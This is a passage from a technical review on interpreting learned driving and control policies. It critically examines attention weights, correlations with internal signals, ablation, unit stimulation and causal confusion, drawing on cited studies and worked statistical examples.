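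The evidence is strongest for results that depend least on interpretation. One group of inputs had no attribution in any sample, which revealed a fault that the Aptiv team could find in the code, correct and check against the agent's performance. The slowing at the end of episodes is visible in the recorded driving, whatever its cause. The claims about shifting attention and anticipation predict how the agents would respond to a different speed or a different position of the second-closest car, but none of the three analyses tested this by changing those inputs.

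## What do correlations with the network's internal signals show?

A network calculates hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers between the observation and the action. These internal signals can contain quantities that are missing from the inputs. For example, a policy that receives a gap and a relative speed might combine them into something like time-to-collision, and an analyst could look for this by correlating the signals with time-to-collision. A correlation only suggests that a signal affects the action. An analyst can test this by overwriting the signal while the network runs and seeing whether the action changes.

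Two of five studies published since 2020 drew their conclusions from recorded signals alone. The other three also changed the network or its input.

### What an attention weight measures

The two studies that relied on recordings both used attention weights. An attention layer compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, the key, which it calculates from each scene element. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average a third set of lists, the values:

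output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of element i, and d is the length of a key. The output is a weighted average of the values, so an element with a large weight can still contribute little if its value is small. Suppose car A has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and car B has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. Car A adds 0.08 to the output and car B adds 0.4, five times as much with a quarter of the weight. Later layers can amplify or cancel either contribution.

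### Three agents with different rewards

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the reward used in training affects a driving agent's attention weights. They compared three agents with the same network design, all trained with SAC in the V-Max simulator on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Agent | Reward at each step | Accuracy on validation scenarios |
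|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road and running a red light | 96.7% |
| Minimal | Basic terms, −0.2 for leaving the route, +0.2 for progress | 97.3% |
| Complete | Minimal terms, +0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding, up to −0.2 for a time-to-collision below 1.5 s | 97.4% |

The observation has 280 elements: 200 points of road geometry, 40 elements for the eight nearest road users at five time steps each, 25 for traffic lights, 10 for the planned route and 5 for the ego vehicle. Benabdelouahad and colleagues added up the weights from the first attention layer by category, so "attention to other road users" is the total weight of the 40 road-user elements.

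They also calculated a risk score from the shortest time-to-collision with any road user:

risk = 1 − time-to-collision / 3 s, limited to between 0 and 1

A time-to-collision of 3 s or more gives a risk of 0, and 1.5 s gives 0.5.

### Pooling the drives or averaging over them

The complete agent drove 50 scenarios, each lasting up to 8 seconds with ten steps per second. Pooled across all 3,676 steps, the Spearman (rank) correlation between risk and attention to other road users was only 0.088. Benabdelouahad and colleagues then calculated the correlation within each scenario, and the average was 0.291 across the 31 scenarios in which risk varied substantially.

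A made-up example shows how pooling can hide a relation:

| Drive | Risk at three moments | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 6%, 7%, 8% |
| Busy junction | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 3%, 4%, 5% |

Attention rises with risk in both drives, so each has a correlation of 1. But the junction has more risk and less attention than the street throughout, so the rank correlation over all six moments is −0.54. Pooling the drives can also create a correlation where neither drive has one. If attention stayed at 3% on the street and 6% at the junction, the pooled correlation would be positive although attention never changed during either drive. The analyst needs the correlation within each drive to find out whether attention responds as danger develops.

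Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the correlations with the Fisher z-transform, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1921:

z = arctanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Suppose two drives have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Their z values are 0.10 and 1.47, which average 0.79, and converting this back with r = tanh(z) gives 0.66. The conversion is useful because r can't exceed 1, so estimates of a strong correlation vary less from sample to sample than estimates of a weak one. On the z scale, both vary by about the same amount. The method also gives strong correlations more influence, which is why the result here is higher than the plain average of 0.5.

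The 95% confidence interval for the average of 0.291 runs from 0.125 to 0.442. Its width implies that the z values have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across scenarios, so a typical scenario's correlation could lie between about −0.2 and 0.66. The interval reflects these differences between scenarios and doesn't assume that the time steps are independent.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that 80.6% of the individual correlations were significant, but this figure is less reliable because the usual significance test ignores autocorrelation. If risk and attention both had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, the 80 steps of a full scenario would provide only about as much evidence of a correlation as four independent steps.

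They call the pooled figure a 3.3-fold underestimate, but the two figures also cover different scenarios, because the pooled one includes 19 in which risk barely varied. Pooling only the other 31 would show how much of the gap comes from the method of averaging.

Dangerous moments may also have more road users nearby, which would fill more of the 40 elements and could raise their total weight. Benabdelouahad and colleagues calculated a partial correlation that controls for the number of road users, and the result fell only from 0.262 to 0.247. The starting value matches neither 0.088 nor 0.291, so it must come from a different selection of steps or a different way of combining them. The small drop makes it unlikely that the number of road users alone explains the correlation, but attention might still follow distance rather than danger, because close vehicles tend to have a short time-to-collision.

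As risk rose, attention to the road geometry tended to fall. Benabdelouahad and colleagues interpret this as a shift from static surroundings to moving threats. But the attention weights add up to 1, so any gain in one category had to come from others, and road geometry started with about half of the total.

In five of 28 high-variation scenarios, attention to other road users fell as risk rose, although Benabdelouahad and colleagues count 31 such scenarios for this agent elsewhere in the paper. They see these cases as real differences in how the agent handles danger, but some may be due to chance because each drive has so few independent moments.

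### Choosing scenarios by their correlation

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report a much higher average correlation, 0.522, for 16 scenarios they call risk-reactive. They chose these scenarios because each had a correlation above 0.3, so the average had to be above 0.3 too.

We can estimate the effect of this selection by supposing that the z values followed a bell curve with an average of zero and the same standard deviation of 0.5. About a quarter of the scenarios would still pass the threshold, and their Fisher average would be about 0.54. The figure of 0.522 therefore adds no evidence that attention generally follows risk.

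In these 16 scenarios, the complete agent's attention to other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The minimal agent's reward has no term for time-to-collision, yet its attention rose proportionally more, from 2.5% to 4.6%. So an agent can develop this pattern without a reward for keeping its distance, perhaps because it learns from the penalty for collisions.

Selection also affects a finding about calm moments, when risk was below 0.2. In 16 of 26 scenarios, the complete agent gave more attention to other road users than the minimal agent did, by an average of 151%. That average leaves out the other ten scenarios, where the gap was absent or reversed. Benabdelouahad and colleagues call the extra attention a "vigilance prior", a lasting habit of monitoring traffic taught by the time-to-collision penalty. But 26 coin tosses would produce at least 16 heads about 16%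 of the time. Percentages also exaggerate differences between small numbers, as in one scenario where attention of 4.2% compared with 0.6% counts as a gap of 564%.

The two agents sometimes showed opposite patterns. In one scenario, attention to other road users correlated with risk at 0.61 for the complete agent and −0.39 for the minimal agent. Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that the minimal agent attends to the road to plan a way around the danger, but they didn't test this. The agents also drove differently, so they faced different situations even in the same scenario.

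In another scenario, the correlation between attention and risk was 0.77 for the complete agent, 0.76 for the minimal agent and 0.99 for the basic agent. The basic agent crashed after 39 steps, even though its attention had followed the rising risk almost perfectly.

### Attention to the route

The largest difference between the agents was in the attention they gave to the planned route:

| | Scenarios | Attention to route | Attention to road geometry |
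|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal agent | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete agent | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% |
| If all elements had equal weight | | 3.6% | 71.4% |

The basic agent had no reward for following the route, so its low figure is plausible, but it comes from only 157 steps in three scenarios, two of which ended in crashes. The comparison between the minimal and complete agents uses data from far more driving. Both have the same reward for following the route, so the difference must come from something else, such as the complete agent's extra reward terms for safety and comfort. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say that these terms moved attention from the route to other road users and the road. The table shows that most of this attention went to the road, since attention to other road users was only 5.6% for the complete agent and 4.2% for the minimal agent.

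They conclude that the reward caused the differences, since the agents shared their design, training data and random seed. A shared seed gives the networks the same initial weights, but different rewards soon lead to different driving and so to different experience. They analyzed only one network per reward, so the effect of the reward can't be separated from the ordinary variation between training runs. The accuracy figures come from three runs per reward, so a next step could be to compare attention across those runs.

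### Do attention weights explain decisions?

Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim only that the reward affects how attention is distributed, not that attention explains what their agents do. They make this distinction because of a long dispute about text-processing networks.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither expectation held consistently in the recurrent networks they tested, which process a text word by word. For movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients, one of those other measures, averaged about 0.37. In one negative review, moving the attention from the word "waste" to "was" left the predicted probability that the review was positive at 0.01.

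Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights for each text separately and detached them from the layers that calculate them, so a trained network might never produce such weights. They instead trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights generally couldn't differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had.

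They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On a task of recognizing diabetes from hospital records, this model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.50 with the alternative weights, and 0.75 with the original network's weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered.

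Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, one that describes how the network actually reached its output. But they think attention may still provide a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible.

Two of their checks would be useful for driving agents. One replaces the learned attention with equal weights. On a news-sorting task, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could explain little of that network's success. The other trains the same network from eight random seeds to measure how much attention varies when only the seed changes. The study of the three rewards lacks this comparison.

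How well attention weights agree with gradients also depends on the network's design. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in simple networks that encode each word separately than in recurrent ones, with a correlation of about 0.65 for movie reviews. In a recurrent network, the vector for one word also contains information about the others, so the attention weight on that vector doesn't apply to that word alone. The highway agent that Bellotti and colleagues studied is more like the simple networks, because it encodes each vehicle separately before its attention layer.

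The dispute remains open, and according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side has conclusive theoretical support. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject the formal arguments against attention and identify a part of it that helped determine the output of language models in their experiments. For driving, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with the effect of removing each road user from the input of an imitation-trained planner. They found that on multi-lane roads and at intersections, attention did not reliably show which road users affected the planner's output.

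The narrower claim by Benabdelouahad and colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. But they also recommend using attention to check that a reward has taught an agent to monitor the right things, and for that it matters whether the attention affects the driving.

### A causal graph without an intervention

Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) went further in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* and tried to infer causes from recorded attention. Their agent controls the throttle and steering on a three-lane road in highway-env. It observes its own vehicle and up to six others, the nearest ahead and behind in its own lane and each neighboring lane. It first learned by imitating another agent and then improved through PPO.

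The agent's attention layer has two heads. Wan and colleagues report that the first head's weights reflect the positions of all neighboring vehicles, while the second head's weights are concentrated on the vehicle ahead. They also plotted the weights during the 10 seconds before each lane change. The leading vehicle in the target lane tended to receive more attention the closer it was. In one change to the left, the attention weight on that vehicle rose during preparation and peaked during the manoeuvre, while the weight on the vehicle ahead in the original lane fell.

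Wan and colleagues then applied iterative causal discovery. This method starts with correlations between vehicles, calculated from the attention matrices, and removes the link between two vehicles if they become independent once it accounts for other vehicles. If vehicle A influences B and B influences C, A and C will be correlated, but their partial correlation given B will be close to zero, so the method removes the direct link between them. Under certain assumptions, the pattern of remaining links can also reveal some of their directions.

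For lane changes to the left, the resulting graphs linked the ego vehicle to the vehicles ahead and behind in the left lane. For changes to the right, the main link was to the vehicle ahead in the right lane. Wan and colleagues conclude that these vehicles causally influence the lane change. They also found what they consider spurious links between other vehicles, so they repeated the analysis with attention from 5 seconds before the lane change, the change itself and 5 seconds after it. The new graphs again linked the ego vehicle mainly to the vehicles in the target lane.

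These links are reasonable, but they describe relations between attention weights and don't show that the agent would steer differently if the vehicle behind in the left lane were absent. Attention weights also add up to 1, so when one vehicle's weight rises, the sum of the others must fall. This creates dependencies even between vehicles that don't influence each other. Wan and colleagues could have tested the conclusion in the same simulator by moving a vehicle and running the network again.

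### Removing parts of the network

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ran a correlation analysis and then deliberately damaged the network. They used DDPG to train agents on three standard control tasks, none of which involved driving: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging up a pole on a cart and then balancing it. Each policy network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units.

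Meyes and colleagues recorded every unit during an episode and calculated its Pearson correlation with the action. They then set a block of neighboring units to zero, ran the task again and compared the score and the correlations with those from before. The blocks covered 5% to 90% of a layer.

When the task was to swing up and balance a pole, most units in the intact agent correlated only weakly with its actions. Removing units 100 to 119 from the first layer made the remaining units' correlations stronger and more varied, and the agent failed. Removing a different block of 20 units usually had little effect on the correlations or the score. Meyes and colleagues concluded that this task requires many units to contribute a little each, rather than a few specialized ones.

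The other results show, however, that the strength of the correlations doesn't indicate in general how well a network works. Removing units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, but the correlations stayed weak on average. In the pendulum task, the agents with strong and varied correlations scored higher, and some damaged networks outperformed the intact one. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer usually made no difference.

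The correlations may also change because the agent fails. An agent that drops the pole spends the rest of the episode in situations that a successful agent never encounters, and its units will correlate differently with its actions there. An analyst could separate the two effects by feeding the same recorded observations to the intact and damaged networks.

The removals show that some blocks of units are necessary for a task, but they don't test whether strongly correlated units matter most. Meyes and colleagues chose the blocks by position in the layer, and the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Removing the most correlated units first, then the least correlated ones, would have tested this directly.

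The layer as a whole was more informative than its individual units. Meyes and colleagues plotted the layer's activations at each moment as a point on a two-dimensional map. While the agent balanced the pole, the activations switched between two states, one for each direction of the cart. This pattern was barely visible in single units, so weak correlations for individual units don't mean that a layer contains little information about the action.

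### Stimulating units in a driving agent

In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues used a similar idea to control driving agents trained with PPO or SAC in the simulator MetaDrive. They took the idea from experiments in which electrically stimulating a monkey's motor cortex produces movements.

Li and colleagues first looked for a unit that varied at the same frequencies as some aspect of the vehicle's motion, such as its speed. They recorded five drives, divided each signal into overlapping windows of 64 steps, and calculated the strength of each frequency in each window. For each aspect of the motion, they chose the unit whose frequency strengths had the smallest total difference from those of the motion.

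Comparing the frequencies of two signals can find relations that an ordinary correlation misses. If a unit's activation rises and falls regularly and the speed follows a quarter of a cycle later, their Pearson correlation is zero, but their frequencies are identical. But two signals can also share frequencies without affecting each other, for example when both follow the bends in the road.

Li and colleagues then determined the direction of the relation from the average delay between the two signals, expressed as a phase angle p:

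coefficient = 1 − 2|p| / π

The coefficient is 1 if the signals rise together and −1 if one rises while the other falls. It is 0 if one signal lags the other by a quarter cycle, so the method finds a match but no direction.

Finally, they replaced the unit's output with the coefficient times a strength, which they usually found by trial and error. A person watched the car and pressed a key to stimulate a unit when a manoeuvre was needed. The agents had trained on 50 maps with light traffic and no obstacles. The test used 20 new maps with three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. The table gives the results for the PPO agent.

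| Who controlled the car | Drives completed | Collisions per drive | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | none |
| Agent, with a person sometimes taking over steering and throttle | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Agent, with a person stimulating units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

The SAC agent also improved from 75% to 95%, and its collisions fell from 5.75 to 0.80 per drive. Part of the improvement comes from the person, who recognized the obstacles and decided when to act. The last column also understates the person's influence, because a key press continues to have an effect after the key is released.

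Still, a person could only steer the car this way if the chosen units affected its motion. This is much stronger evidence than matching frequencies. But it doesn't show that the agent normally uses the same units to control its speed or position, since a constant, forced output may be unlike anything in ordinary driving. Stimulating randomly chosen units just as strongly would show how much the frequency matching contributes.

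### Correlated features in a camera-based planner

The most detailed comparison between correlations and interventions is in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on 250,000 samples of recorded driving, without reinforcement learning. The planner takes a front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and selects the one with the best predicted score.

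The network summarizes the situation in 384 numbers just before it proposes the paths. A single number may respond to several unrelated things, so Gagvani and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the numbers from 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at once. This limit encourages each feature to represent something more specific.

They then correlated each pair of features to measure how consistently the two were active in the same scenes, using 106,360 scenes that the planner hadn't trained on. Linking all pairs with a correlation of at least 0.35 produced four clusters, of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. In the scenes that activated them most, the clusters corresponded to driving straight slowly or standing still, turning left, driving straight fast, and turning right.

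The number of clusters depends on the threshold. At 0.20, almost all the features merged into one cluster, while at 0.40 there were six, two of them with only three features each. A different clustering method, which doesn't use a threshold, assigned 94.3% of the features to the same groups, so the main division seems robust.

Gagvani and colleagues used the most active cluster to guess the driving instruction in each scene, and 98.3% of the guesses were correct. Because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs, this shows that the features preserve the instruction, not that the planner derived the route from the image. Most scenes also involve driving straight, so always guessing "straight" would be correct in roughly 78% to 89% of them, based on the accuracies for the three instructions (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right).

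To measure the camera's influence, the researchers combined each of 9,000 images with every instruction and with two motion histories, one stationary and one at a steady speed. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and the motion history.

They also changed the images with an AI image editor. In one scene, turning a green traffic light red strongly changed a few features and replaced the planned path with a stop. Adding a stop sign to another scene shortened the path. Some edits failed, for example by deleting parked cars while adding a sign, so not every change in the features comes from the intended object.

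In the last test, Gagvani and colleagues changed the features themselves. They raised one feature at a time, converted the result back into the planner's 384 numbers and recalculated the path. Raising one feature increased the planned braking in all 64 scenes they tested. But across the features that responded most to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian, braking changed in the expected direction only 61% of the time. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17.

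For each of 270 features, they also compared its ordinary correlation with an aspect of the planned path against the change in the path when they raised the feature. If correlations were a reliable guide to a feature's effect, the two would nearly always have the same sign.

| Aspect of the planner's output | Features for which the signs agree | Correlation between the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
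| Sideways position at the end of the path | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.29 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Gap between the best two scores | 58.1% | 0.23 |
| Spread of the proposed paths | 61.5% | 0.23 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the sign of a correlation was a poor guide to a feature's effect. But for sideways position and braking, the second column of numbers suggests that the size of a correlation is also somewhat informative. For curvature, the correlations had the wrong sign more than half the time, which Gagvani and colleagues attribute to the measure's numerical sensitivity.

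A feature's correlation with braking can easily be misleading. Suppose the feature represents a red light and is active mainly while the car is already waiting. A stationary car doesn't need to brake, so the correlation would be negative, yet raising the feature in a moving car could make the planner brake. The correlations and interventions may also disagree partly because the correlations cover all the scenes, while the interventions cover only the 64 in which each feature was most active.

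All these tests measured planned paths. The planner never drove the car, so the effect of a changed feature over a whole drive is still unknown.

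## When does a correlation misdescribe the policy?

Correlations between raw inputs and actions can be as misleading as those between the camera-based planner's features and its braking. We can study this with the car-following policy because we know its rule: acceleration = 0.2 × gap error + 0.5 × relative speed. If its correlations suggest a different rule, the cause must be the traffic, the choice of variables or the measure.

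### The same policy in different traffic

So far, the two inputs have varied independently. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of r. Each of the two terms still has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so the acceleration has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2r, and each term has a covariance of 1 + r with the acceleration. This gives

correlation of either input with acceleration = (1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √[(1 + r) / 2]

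The table shows the result for three kinds of traffic. The last two columns give the slope of a line fitted to acceleration against one input at a time.

| r | Correlation of either input with acceleration | Slope for gap error alone | Slope for relative speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.9 |

A negative r could come from recordings of the ego vehicle catching up with slower cars, where the gap is too long at first but shrinking, so the two terms partly cancel. A positive r could come from recordings of slow cars cutting in just ahead, where the gap is too short and still shrinking. An analyst comparing the two recordings might conclude that the policy had become three times as responsive, although its formula is the same in both.

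The correlations also depend on how much each input varies. If all the cars drove at nearly the same speed, the standard deviation of the relative speed might fall from 2 to 0.5 m/s. With independent inputs, the correlation between relative speed and acceleration would then drop from 0.71 to 0.24, and the correlation between gap error and acceleration would rise to 0.97.

Multiple regression, which fits a coefficient to every input at once, solves this problem for a linear policy. It returns 0.2 and 0.5 in all three rows of the table. Real policies are nonlinear, so their regression coefficients still depend somewhat on which situations the recording contains. Feeding two policies the same recorded observations therefore makes them easier to compare. If each policy is analyzed on its own drives, differences in traffic are hard to separate from differences between the policies.

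### An input that the policy ignores

The lead vehicle's brake light can correlate with the acceleration even though the formula doesn't use it. If r is 0 and the light has a correlation of −0.8 with relative speed and 0 with gap error, its covariance with the acceleration comes entirely from the speed term. Its correlation with the acceleration is then −0.8 / √2 = −0.57, which is stronger than the 0.32 that each of the formula's two inputs had in the catching-up traffic.

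Two inputs can also vary together because something outside the observation affects both. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness doesn't cause traffic, but both follow the daily rhythm of human activity. If a policy slows in heavy traffic, its speed will correlate with brightness even if it ignores brightness.

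Partial correlation can show that the policy does not use the brake light, but only if the analyst controls for the right variable. Controlling for relative speed reduces the light's correlation with acceleration from −0.57 to 0, because −0.57 is the product of the light's correlation with relative speed (−0.8) and relative speed's correlation with acceleration (0.71). Controlling for gap error instead strengthens the light's correlation to −0.8, because the remaining variation in acceleration comes from relative speed, which the light predicts well. A regression on all three inputs gives the correct coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.

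### Near-duplicates and missing inputs

Regression can separate the effects of two inputs only if the data include moments when they differ. Suppose the observation contains two readings of relative speed with a correlation of 0.999, and the policy uses only one of them. Suppose also that the acceleration includes other variation, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², that a linear fit can't explain. With 185 independent samples, the standard error of the speed coefficient would be 0.037 if the regression included only the reading the policy uses. Including both readings would multiply the standard error by 1 / √(1 − 0.999²), or about 22, to 0.82. If the estimate equaled the true coefficient of 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.1 to 2.1.

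Partial correlation has the same weakness. Under the original noise-free rule, the reading that the policy uses has a partial correlation of only 0.04 with acceleration, controlling for the duplicate. The analyst might conclude that the policy ignores relative speed. If the two readings were identical, coefficients of 0.5 and 0 would fit exactly as well as 0 and 0.5, or 10 and −9.5, no matter how long the recording was. The analyst can report a joint effect for the pair or collect drives in which the two readings differ.

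A missing input causes a different error, and more data doesn't help with that either. If the analyst leaves relative speed out of the regression, the brake light takes its place. For a light that is on half the time, the fitted rule is

acceleration = 0.2 × gap error − 1.6 × light + constant

so the light appears to reduce the acceleration by 1.6 m/s². This wrong rule explains 82% of the variation in acceleration, so a good fit is no protection.

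A missing input can also hide a real effect. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) gives an example in which an outcome equals 2A − 2U + 4C plus noise. The variable U is unrecorded and tends to rise by one unit when A does. After adjusting for C, an analyst finds no relation between A and the outcome, although A has an effect of 2. This happens only if the effects of A and U cancel exactly, so many methods for inferring causes assume that it doesn't.

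An analyst with access to the policy can record everything it receives, but analysts often use hand-picked quantities instead, such as what a person in the car could see. Yin and colleagues compared their camera-based policy, Alberti, with a position-based policy that receives the exact positions of other road users, even those behind buildings. At blind corners with no hidden vehicle, the position-based policy accelerated, while Alberti stayed as cautious as when a vehicle was there. Empty and occupied blind corners look the same from the driver's seat, so no correlation with visible quantities could explain why the position-based policy treated them differently. Yin and colleagues found the reason by removing nearby road users from the observation, 88,000 times over 16 scenes. Removing a completely hidden road user still changed the position-based policy's probability of braking, but had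 no effect on Alberti's.

### Control that accumulates

An input can determine the action and still have almost no correlation with it. This happens in a controller that keeps adjusting the throttle until the speed error is gone:

rate of change of throttle = k × (target speed − actual speed)

Write u for the throttle, measured from its average. Over a drive of length T, the covariance between the throttle and its rate of change is

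(1/T) × ∫ u × (du/dt) dt = [u(T)² − u(0)²] / (2T)

The throttle can only vary between 0 and 1, so the part in brackets stays between −1 and 1 however long the drive is. Because it is divided by T, the covariance approaches zero as T grows. The speed error is the rate of change divided by k, so its covariance with the throttle also approaches zero. As long as the speed and throttle keep varying, their correlation approaches zero as the drive gets longer, even though the speed error is the only thing that moves the throttle.

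Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, proves the general result that a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change over a long run. Kennaway also simulated a controller of this kind for a million time steps. The controller senses one quantity and acts to keep it at zero against a randomly varying disturbance that it doesn't sense. The table gives the correlations from one run.

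| Pair | Direct connection? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and the sensed quantity | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and the sensed quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Controller's output and the disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Two unrelated series of this kind would often have correlations of up to about ±0.05, so the first two values are indistinguishable from zero. Unlike the example with U, this pattern doesn't depend on a chance cancellation, because a good controller's output offsets the disturbance, so the quantity it senses hardly varies.

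Mutual information and distance correlation can reveal relations that correlation misses, but their results depend on how often the analyst samples. Kennaway simulated a smooth random voltage across a capacitor and the resulting current, which is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. When the two are sampled often and plotted against each other, the points form visible loops. When the samples are so far apart that successive voltages are nearly independent, the points form a shapeless cloud and the mutual information is close to zero. Thinning a recording to get independent samples can therefore destroy the evidence of this kind of relation.

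With discrete time steps, the correlation is small but not zero. If the throttle has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, the speed error correlates at 0.16 with the throttle just after the update and at −0.16 with the throttle just before it. Pairing actions with the wrong time step would therefore reverse the sign.

Correlating the speed error with the change in throttle fixes this and gives a correlation of 1. The problem affects policies with memory, which can add up past errors internally, and policies whose actions are increments, such as a change in steering angle. The analyst therefore has to know what the policy stores in memory and what its actions do. In highway-env, the actions "faster" and "slower" shift a target speed, so an analyst can avoid the problem by correlating inputs with the chosen action instead of the resulting target speed.

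A policy without memory isn't always safe from it, because the car itself accumulates acceleration into speed. Suppose a policy chooses

acceleration = 0.5 × (speed limit − own speed)

on a road where the limit keeps changing, and the car carries out the command exactly. The acceleration is then the rate of change of the car's own speed, so the two are almost uncorrelated in a long drive. This is true whatever the policy's rule is. Here the coefficient of own speed is −0.5, and a regression that includes the speed limit recovers it.

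In the car-following example, relative speed is the rate of change of the gap error if the desired gap is fixed, so by the same reasoning the two should be nearly uncorrelated over a long drive. Correlations as strong as −0.8 or 0.8 would require a recording of only selected moments or a desired gap that changes with speed.

Kennaway's simulations include a controller without memory that responds to the difference between a target and a sensed quantity. It kept the quantity so close to the target that the two had a correlation of 0.997. Its output had correlations of only 0.034 and −0.041 with the target and the quantity, but 1 with the difference. If a driving policy receives its speed and its target speed as separate inputs, the analyst should therefore also correlate its actions with the difference between the two speeds.

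### Throttle on a hill

Cruise control is an everyday example of a high correlation with something the controller never observes. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulated a 1,600 kg car with a target speed of 20 m/s. The controller receives only the speed and the target speed, and sets

throttle = 0.5 × speed error + 0.1 × accumulated speed error

After 5 seconds on a level road, the car reaches a hill. The throttle rises from 0.17 to almost fully open, but the speed never drops more than 1 m/s below the target and is back at 20 m/s after about 20 seconds. The controller then receives the same two inputs as on the level road, yet the throttle is several times as high. The difference comes from the accumulated error, and an analyst who recorded only the current inputs wouldn't have that.

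On a road with many long hills, the throttle would follow the slope closely and have little relation to the speed. An analyst could easily conclude that the controller measures the slope and ignores the speed, when in fact it measures the speed and ignores the slope. Economists know a version of this mistake as Milton Friedman's thermostat. Washington Monthly quotes a blog's example of a passenger who knows nothing about cars, watching a driver try to keep a constant speed on a hilly road. If the driver succeeded perfectly, the passenger would see no relation between the pedal and the speed.

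The simplest way to avoid misreading a correlation is to check the policy's list of inputs. If the road's slope isn't on the list and the policy can't observe it any other way, the correlation between slope and throttle must be indirect. Logging the slope from the simulator is still worthwhile, because it explains why the throttle varies.

The pattern can also help to identify which quantity a policy holds steady. Kennaway describes a test that starts with something that should disturb a quantity, such as a hill that should slow the car. If the quantity hardly changes, the analyst looks for an output that moved to oppose the disturbance. For a car-following policy, one could vary the lead vehicle's speed and check whether the distance or the time gap stays more constant. The disturbance has to be mild enough for the policy to handle. In the cruise-control simulation, a steeper hill of 6 degrees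 drives the throttle to its limit, where it can no longer respond to the slope.

### When the policy has learned the wrong cue

In the cases so far, the policies were sound but the correlations were misleading. A policy can also learn to rely on a misleading cue, a problem known as causal confusion. A high correlation between the cue and the policy's actions then correctly reflects the policy's rule, but the rule is bad.

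Correlations alone can't reliably separate the two cases. Suppose a second policy receives the gap error and the brake light but not the relative speed, and learns to copy the car-following policy as closely as possible. It would learn the wrong rule from the regression above, with a coefficient of −1.6 for the light. Both policies then have substantial correlations with all three quantities, with the same signs:

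| Quantity | Original policy, which ignores the light | Copy, which ignores relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap error | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Relative speed | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Brake light | −0.57 | −0.62 |

If the lead vehicle's brake light failed, the original would drive as before, while the copy would respond too little to a closing gap.

The best-known account of the problem is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). It describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict most braking from this light, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. When driving, the network would brake only if the light was already on, so it would never start braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies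 with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the light.

The dashboard story is only an illustration, but de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine also ran experiments. They added the expert's previous action to the observation in two standard control tasks and three Atari games. The imitators generally performed worse with this extra information, although they predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information even had a lower prediction error than the one without it.

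For driving, they reproduced results by Wang and colleagues, who had trained imitators in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

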